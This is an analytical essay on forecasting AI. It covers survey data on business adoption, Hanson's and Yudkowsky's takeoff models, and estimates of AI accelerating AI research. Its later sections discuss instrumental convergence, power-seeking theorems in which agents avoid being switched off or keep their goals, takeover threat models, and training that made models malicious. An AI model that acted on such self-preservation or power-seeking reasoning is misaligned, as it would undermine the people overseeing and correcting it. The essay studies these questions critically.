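Unlike the other three forecasts, the slow-adoption forecast can be checked against new data every two weeks. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, while the question still covered only the production of goods or services. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. A forecaster who missed the change in wording would have concluded that AI use had suddenly almost doubled.

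On the new question, the figure for all businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. This is slightly surprising if caution slows adoption most where mistakes can kill, though the health care figure also includes clinics that use AI only to write their bills.

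IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that 24.2% of businesses said yes between 19 October and 1 November 2026, slightly below the previous 24.6%. But the bureau had just changed its wording again. Following an executive order, the question now uses the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes therefore rose, from 24.6/90.4 = 27.2% to 24.2/86.1 = 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but one survey taken just after such a change is no evidence that businesses are giving up on AI.

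An earlier apparent decline is a useful warning here. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the Census figures suggested that large companies were beginning to use AI less. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). He found that use among businesses with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, averaged over six surveys. The decline clearly did not last, although the old and new figures can't be joined into one series because the survey question changed.

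If the share of all businesses using AI kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year from its level in early October 2026, it would reach half in late 2029. If it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, it would get there about a year earlier. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects something similar for its members. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), the OECD reports that 20.3% of firms and 52.1% of large firms used AI in 2025, and projects that these shares will rise to about 45% and more than 80% by 2030.

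If half of all businesses used AI by about 2029, reaching that share would have taken only seven years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, compared with some four decades for electricity in factories. This gap is weaker evidence against the forecast of slow adoption than it seems, because the two figures measure different things. David's figure is electricity's share of the power that factories used, whereas the Census survey counts a business as a user of AI even if just one employee used a chatbot for a minor task.

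*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) has a figure closer to David's measure, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. On this very rough comparison, AI in offices is about where electric motors were in factories in 1899.

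Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three, which is noticeable but not revolutionary. The Census results are similar. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

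Surveys of small businesses find higher AI use than the Census, whose figures for businesses with fewer than 50 employees are all between 21% and 24%. The US Chamber of Commerce found that 66% of small businesses use AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had been through its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These people are probably keener to use AI than most owners, but the gap between use and full integration is still what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

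### What people report, and what it proves

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than firms have reorganized around it. Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না* reports the first results of a Gallup and Microsoft survey conducted in 37 countries between April and July 2026. In Singapore, 46% of people used AI every day and another 16% every week. Microsoft separately estimates, from the use of its own products, that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI between April and June 2026. Electricity reached half of American homes more than forty years after New York's first power station opened in 1882.

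Electricity is a poor guide to how quickly people adopt AI, because electricity required new wires to every house, while AI reaches people through phones and networks they already have. Where those are missing, AI also spreads slowly. In Bangladesh, where more than four in ten households have no internet user, 64% of people had not heard of AI and fewer than 2% used it daily.

So the consumer data support fast adoption, while the business data support slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor reconcile the two in a later companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by distinguishing instant access to a tool from its integration into the way people work, which takes time. The distinction is reasonable, and the executives' 1.5 hours a week support it. But it means that no number of users, however high, can refute their forecast. Testing it would require tracking hours of use,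 the share of tasks that firms hand over completely to AI, or output per worker.

Even those measures would not yet distinguish their view from its main rivals. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that they argue from AI's gradual effects to its continuity with past technologies, which does not follow because the effects might later stop being gradual. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he expected little effect on economic output until AI could bypass the human economy. He and Narayanan disagree about almost everything else, but both would have predicted that most firms would report no change in employment by 2026, so the surveys give no reason to prefer either view.

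The data do count against a third group, who expected today's AI to transform most businesses within a year or two of its release. Better evidence on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Narayanan would come later, from firms with access to AI that can do nearly all of their office work. If those firms still took decades to reorganize, that would strongly support the comparison with electricity. Until then, the comparison is most useful for questions about the next few years, such as how soon an ordinary insurance company will work differently, and least useful for questions about what happens once AI can do the reorganizing itself.

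## Choosing between rival models of how fast AI improves

Businesses and governments will have much less time to adapt to AI if its progress suddenly speeds up. Hanson and Yudkowsky have both expected some kind of speed-up, but they use different abstractions to predict it. Hanson groups the arrival of capable machines with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, each of which made the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky groups AI with natural selection and human thought as processes that search for better designs, and expects the search to go very differently once AI can improve itself.

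### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He found that three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time, fit the record well. He also listed the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, measured by the size of the largest brain rather than by economic output.

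| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Industry comes so late because the model has it replacing farming very gradually, and only overtaking it in 2020.

Each mode grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If a new mode speeds up growth by one of the same three factors, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. Hanson thought such a dramatic change was likely within a century, though he acknowledged that the economy might hit physical limits first. He was much vaguer about the date, because different ways of comparing the modes gave dates from 1976 to 2120.

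The two-week figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the curve he preferred. But this sum splits the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and the next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson used only the data up to 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred curve predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

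The preferred curve has also predicted growth poorly since then. If industry and farming contribute equally in 2020, the economy should be growing at about half of industry's full rate and doubling every 12 or 13 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later debate, the economy doubles about every 25 years.

The data for prehistory are also very thin. Hanson relied on estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. That 50-fold increase over 1.25 million years is 5.6 doublings, or one roughly every 220,000 years. Halving the later estimate would raise the doubling time only to about 270,000 years, so its rough size is fairly reliable. But two estimates can't show whether growth was steady between them.

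In 2013 Hanson called the record a "useful if weak data-driven prior", and denied that any hidden law makes such events alike or determines when they happen. He also concluded that better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause of the last three jumps in growth, and that each jump spread its gains more equally than the one before. The more equal gains matter most for his dispute with Yudkowsky, because they suggest that even a very fast new growth mode would enrich much of the world, not just the owner of one AI.

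### Yudkowsky's feedback argument

Near the start of the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to make better tools, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1968 Engelbart's team had built a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, partly to get better at building tools. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

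In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure partly to a lack of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. A computer mouse makes its inventor only slightly better at inventing, whereas each improvement to an AI that could do AI research would also improve the researcher.

Yudkowsky developed this argument in a later post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He thought a system that improves its own ability to make improvements would probably either stall or take off, because steady growth requires a coincidence. Suppose the designers of a chip are programs running on it, and they need two years to double its speed. If the next doubling takes the same amount of thought, they will finish it in one year, and the one after that in six months. However many doublings there are, they will all fit into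 four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. If each doubling takes four times as much thought as the last, the designers will need two years, then four, then eight. The pace stays the same only if each doubling takes exactly twice as much thought as the last.

### One equation for both models

A single equation can represent both men's views:

dA/dt = cA^φ.

A is the level of the technology, c sets the speed at the start, and the exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly the present level affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^(φ−1). This rate falls as A rises if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1. In the chip designer example, φ is 2 if every doubling takes the same amount of thought.

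If A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, the solution is e^(0.1t) for φ = 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + 0.1(1 − φ)t]^(1/(1−φ)).

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

With φ = 0.5, progress never stops, so "stalls" is slightly too strong a word. The first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. With φ = 1.5, the first three doublings take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years.

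In Hanson's model, φ is 1 within each mode, and a new mode raises c, which is about 0.0008 a year for farming and 0.11 for industry. In Yudkowsky's model, φ rises above 1 once AI systems do the research. A forecaster who sees progress speed up therefore has to work out whether c has jumped, in which case the doubling time will become constant again, or φ is above 1, in which case the doubling time will keep shrinking.

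Early data hardly help a forecaster choose between the models. After five years, the values for φ = 0.5 and φ = 1.5 are only about 14% apart, and measurements of AI progress are often less precise than that. The forecaster also has to estimate c from the same data. If c is 0.114 for φ = 0.5 and 0.088 for φ = 1.5, all three curves pass through 1.65 in year 5 and are never more than about 3% apart before then. By year 20, the curve for φ = 0.5 has reached 4.6 and the curve for φ = 1.5 about 75.

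No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation with φ above 1 must fail at some point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a curve of this kind for the world's population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for a long time, but began to slow within a decade because people had fewer children. Hanson tried a similar curve for world output. His curve reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

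### Judging each model by its author's standard

Hanson's growth-mode model only partly meets his own standard, which is that a model should have a record of use on related problems. Economists have long used exponential growth to describe particular periods, but his forecast also assumes that the changes between periods resemble one another. Hanson wrote in 1998 that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled human history as a sequence of such modes. The forecast is also hard to test. One commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most readers will be dead before anyone can check it.

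Growth economics has another model that meets Hanson's standard better. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described technological progress with an equation much like the one above, plus a term for the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that estimates of φ for a fixed number of researchers are well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. These industries have kept growing only by employing ever more researchers. This is evidence against a take-off driven by better technology alone, but the extra researchers were all human. If AI systems can do the research, better technology also supplies more researchers.

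Yudkowsky wants a model to follow the causes, and his identifies a feedback that the growth modes leave out. But knowing that the feedback exists doesn't tell us how strong it is, which depends on other causes, such as how quickly good ideas run out and how much computing power researchers need to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. A faster thinker may choose better experiments, but still has to wait for the results.

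The feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI agents make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from $2 million to $1.01 million, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. After that, further progress on the cheap process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A single value of φ cannot describe it, because φ would be high at first and low later.

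*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) makes a similar point by comparing an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of how hard the remaining improvements are to find. According to The Decoder, a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. The full speedup is equivalent to roughly 350 successive 1% gains, or 5,600 hours of work. When METR gave six AI models the already heavily improved version, they made only small contributions.

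Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has argued for a more gradual take-off, raised a different objection. Before any AI is great at improving itself, he wrote, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. He accepted that the feedback from self-improvement would eventually lead to runaway growth, but expected people to see it strengthen first. This seems right, but it doesn't show how long the mediocre stage lasts.

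The best available way to combine the two approaches is to add Yudkowsky's feedback to Jones's equation and measure how strong that feedback is, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do.

### What has happened since 2008

According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2008 Hanson expected a gradual change over decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected a change that might take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky thought it likely that a cheap, unnoticed AI, "a mere 'small project machine in a basement'", could become powerful enough to take over the world in perhaps a weekend.

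AI has instead improved over many years, largely in public, at several large companies that spend enormous sums on computing. Hanson's picture of many competitors building on one another's work was much closer to this than the basement scenario was. But he wrongly expected the first capable AIs to be emulations, which are software copies of individual human brains. Machine learning has advanced far faster than brain copying.

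Yudkowsky has since remarked that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled up earlier than in the scenario he had defended. AI systems learned to write software and prove theorems mainly while humans were still designing them and using more chips and data. This counts against Hanson's expectation of slow progress, but it doesn't support the feedback argument, because the progress came before AI systems did much of the research. A forecaster who relied on Yudkowsky's model would have correctly predicted fast progress, but that progress had little to do with the feedback the model described.

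Neither man's most dramatic forecast has come true or had a fair test. Hanson forecast a world economy that doubles every two weeks, but his dates for that run into the next century. Christiano proposed a test that would come sooner. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and neither has happened yet.

### Measuring the feedback

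Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. In the equation above, this means φ is above 1 once the help from AI is included. They estimate the feedback's strength by following an improvement once around the loop.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. This efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which suggests that in the long run 1% more research effort raises efficiency by about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than about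 15%.

Nobody has measured that last quantity directly. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below 15%. For the loop to sustain itself, research would have to have become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

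Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an eightfold rise in the lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is equally uncertain, with one recent estimate at tenfold rather than threefold. The table shows how these choices affect the strength of the feedback, with all else equal. A strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

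| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if algorithms improve 3× a year | Strength if they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8× | 14% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Choosing a different published estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore reverse the conclusion, even with the same model and the same fourfold figure. The right-hand column is probably too high, because a tenfold gain may partly reflect a recent surge in the use of AI for research. If research effort has also grown faster than threefold, each unit of effort has achieved less. Still, the calculation is too sensitive to its inputs to settle whether the feedback is above or below the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team called their estimates "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended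 acceleration.

They also expect the feedback to get stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 could do none of their work. So an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest point.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR published more direct evidence in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR saw internal test scores, data on training and three unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI for research. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*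 gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, starting in October 2025.

METR ruled out increased computing power for training as the explanation. It thought new data, extra staff or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure, so progress might not be speeding up on work whose quality is harder to judge.

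Anthropic's own assessments changed quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

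At OpenAI, too, AI is doing more of the research, though very unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, well short of fourfold.

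Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research output has to more than double for the overall pace of progress to double, because AI does not directly supply more chips. Suppose that half of past progress came from computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

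METR's finding is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If the feedback strength is 0.5 and human researchers find a 1% improvement, the better AI finds another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, but the growth rate levels off. If the strength is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before, and the growth rate keeps rising until some bottleneck stops it.

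What METR saw fits both a one-time jump in the growth rate and a continuing acceleration. Rodriguez describes a line through Anthropic's test scores that suddenly became about twice as steep in October 2025. A steeper straight line on the Epoch index would mean a higher but constant growth rate, like the jump in c in Hanson's model, whereas Yudkowsky's model requires the line to keep getting steeper. A year of scores, with a speed-up somewhere between 1.3 and 3, is too little to distinguish the two. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. That assumption will look wrong if Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2027 is still about twice what it was before October 2025, despite much better AI.

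## Predicting an AI's behaviour by treating it as an ideal agent

To predict what more advanced AI systems will do, many forecasters use an idealization from economics and decision theory, the *expected-utility maximizer*. This imaginary agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, and always chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

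Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. The main road will certainly make the parcel late, so its expected utility is 4. A short cut gives a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of losing the parcel, so its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot takes the short cut because its expected utility is higher.

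This model assumes that the robot's preferences are consistent. The robot can compare any two outcomes, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The model also assumes unlimited computation. A town with 20 junctions and three roads at each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, routes, and the ideal robot considers all of them. The numbers 10, 4 and 0 are assumed never to change. The model leaves out how the robot was trained, the mistakes it makes and any tendency to want different things on different days.

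A forecaster who knows an ideal agent's goals and abilities can predict roughly what it will achieve without knowing how it thinks. But nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, so the model is useful only if agents with very different goals behave alike.

### Different goals, similar plans

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced agent would try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goal. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if people switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, known as the *instrumental convergence* thesis, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to argue, with many hedges, that the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine may be a catastrophe for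 humanity.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will try to get something from the fact that having it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first.

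People sometimes reply that such projects will cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already guessing at the agent's desires. That seems only partly right, because a more capable agent also needs less time for a project and fails less often, which makes the project more attractive for a wide range of goals.

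### One outcome or three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalised part of the thesis as a theorem. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are like the Markov chains described earlier except that an agent's actions affect which state comes next. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

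An agent at a fork can go left to outcome A and stay there forever, or go right, choose between outcomes B, C and D, and stay in the one it chose. The agent maximises its average reward in the long run, so it will go to whichever outcome has the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently at random from the same range, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so going right is best three times in four.

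The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these A gets the highest reward, so going left is best, and in the other 18 going right is best. The general proof also works by rearranging rewards. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, every reward function that favours the left has its own rearranged version that favours the right, so going right is best in at least half of the rearrangements.

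Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as the reward it can achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck at A can expect ½ on average. An agent that can still choose between B, C and D can expect ¾, the average of the highest of three such numbers. In this example, the move that is usually best is therefore also the one that leaves the agent with more power.

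The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If A is "switched off" and the agent could settle in 999 other outcomes, avoiding A is best in 99.9% of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one final screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

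However, gaining power is not always the best move. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes to three possible outcomes. The first leads quickly to two of them. The second keeps all three available but takes longer to reach those two. The second route gives the agent more power (¾ against ⅔), but an agent that dislikes delay even slightly should take it only if the third outcome is the best, which happens one time in three. Turner repeated this example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

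### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem covers optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The policies developers get from training are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not shown this.

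A trained system may not aim at the reward. The video-game program ran past the coin, for example, so anyone who treated it as an ideal coin collector would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Developers also don't choose reward functions at random. If they deliberately give A the 9, an optimal agent goes left every time. The figure of three in four applies to a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals, and isn't a reason to expect three in four real AI systems to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about designers, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage some harmful form of power-seeking.

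### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking what she is likely to choose. If she makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one gives her vast resources. But when she faces a series of choices, some kinds of action become more likely.

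In one of Gallow's examples, each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are 30 prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, she has a 29/30 probability of waiting on the first day. So Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave it more options later.

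He denies that this amounts to a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she is still alive. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette, so all else being equal, she is more likely to play. This odd example shows that counting possible choices can favour a serious risk of death.

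Gallow finds two other biases, one towards actions whose results are more certain and one towards keeping one's present desires. He considers the second the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her whichever of the two results she prefers, while changing them gives her a third result, *a* with new desires. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the stronger claim that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational about means.

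None of these biases makes any particular action likely. A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

Gallow also criticizes formal models in which the agent cares only about a few outcomes and not about how it reaches them. An AI that loves calculating π might dislike interrupting its work to take over the world. Such preferences can change a model's predictions. Suppose that B, C and D, the outcomes on the right-hand side of Turner's fork, all require a journey, and that the agent is equally likely to love or hate journeys. If its feeling about journeys matters far more than the differences between outcomes, the chance that it takes the right-hand path falls from three in four to about one in two, because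 the journey makes B, C and D all better or all worse.

### Whether consistency implies goals

One common defence of the assumption that an advanced AI will resemble an ideal agent is that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She swaps her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. She has an apple again but has lost three cents. A capable agent would presumably stop losing money like this. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. Some people conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals.

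AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why the AI researcher Rohin Shah rejects the last step. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other, so consistency does not rule out any behaviour. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching forever and 0 to everything else. Even the trader may be consistent if she enjoys trading in circles, just as a traveller who buys a return ticket ends up back home with less money but doesn't feel cheated.

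*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's logic technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that there is still pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely, which excludes the twitching robot.

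The best reply is that developers usually train AI by grading results, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system that wanders in circles gets worse grades than one that finishes the job, so training tends to remove any preference for going in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, but it relies on a fact about training that isn't part of the theorem. Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he argues that mathematics alone can't establish this.

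The distinction matters for forecasting because training can change. Forecasters have more reason to treat a system as an agent with distant aims if developers reward it for completing a month-long project than if they reward it only for its next sentence.

### The predictor and its characters

The main rival simplification treats a language model as a predictor. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. To do this well, it has to continue a physics lecture as a physicist would and a villain's speech as the villain would. On this view, the model imitates many characters rather than having a single set of aims, and the text so far determines which one is likely to appear.

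Suppose an AI that predicts text gives a 90% chance that the next speaker in a conversation is a patient teacher and a 10% chance that he is a sarcastic crank. If the speaker then writes something rude, which the crank is 20 times as likely to do, the odds on the crank rise from 1/9 to 20/9, or a probability of 69%, and the AI will continue mostly in the crank's manner. Someone who treated the AI as an agent with fixed goals would find this change hard to explain.

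This model accounts well for Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code can make a language model malicious on unrelated subjects, unless the training data give an innocent reason for the code. Malicious programmers write code with hidden flaws, so the training may have made a malicious character more likely. With an innocent reason, the same code could come from an honest teacher preparing a security class.

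The predictor is an idealization too, since no language model predicts text perfectly. It also leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for helpful answers and successful work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are not optimizers before this stage, and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers. The more developers rely on such rewards, the less they can expect the model to behave like a pure predictor.

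An AI that is only a predictor can still be harmful, because a good imitation of a ruthless general has to include good plans. Treating an AI as a predictor can therefore lead to the same forecast for a single conversation as treating it as an ideal agent. The forecasts differ mainly in whether the same aims will appear in the next conversation.

### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two at a time and had it choose one by answering "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers concentrated on the most informative comparisons. They also presented each chosen pair in both orders and pooled the answers, in case a model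 favoured whichever option came first.

They then tried to find a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In their version, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 0.74 higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 70% of the time.

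Such functions fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences formed cycles, like the trader's, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

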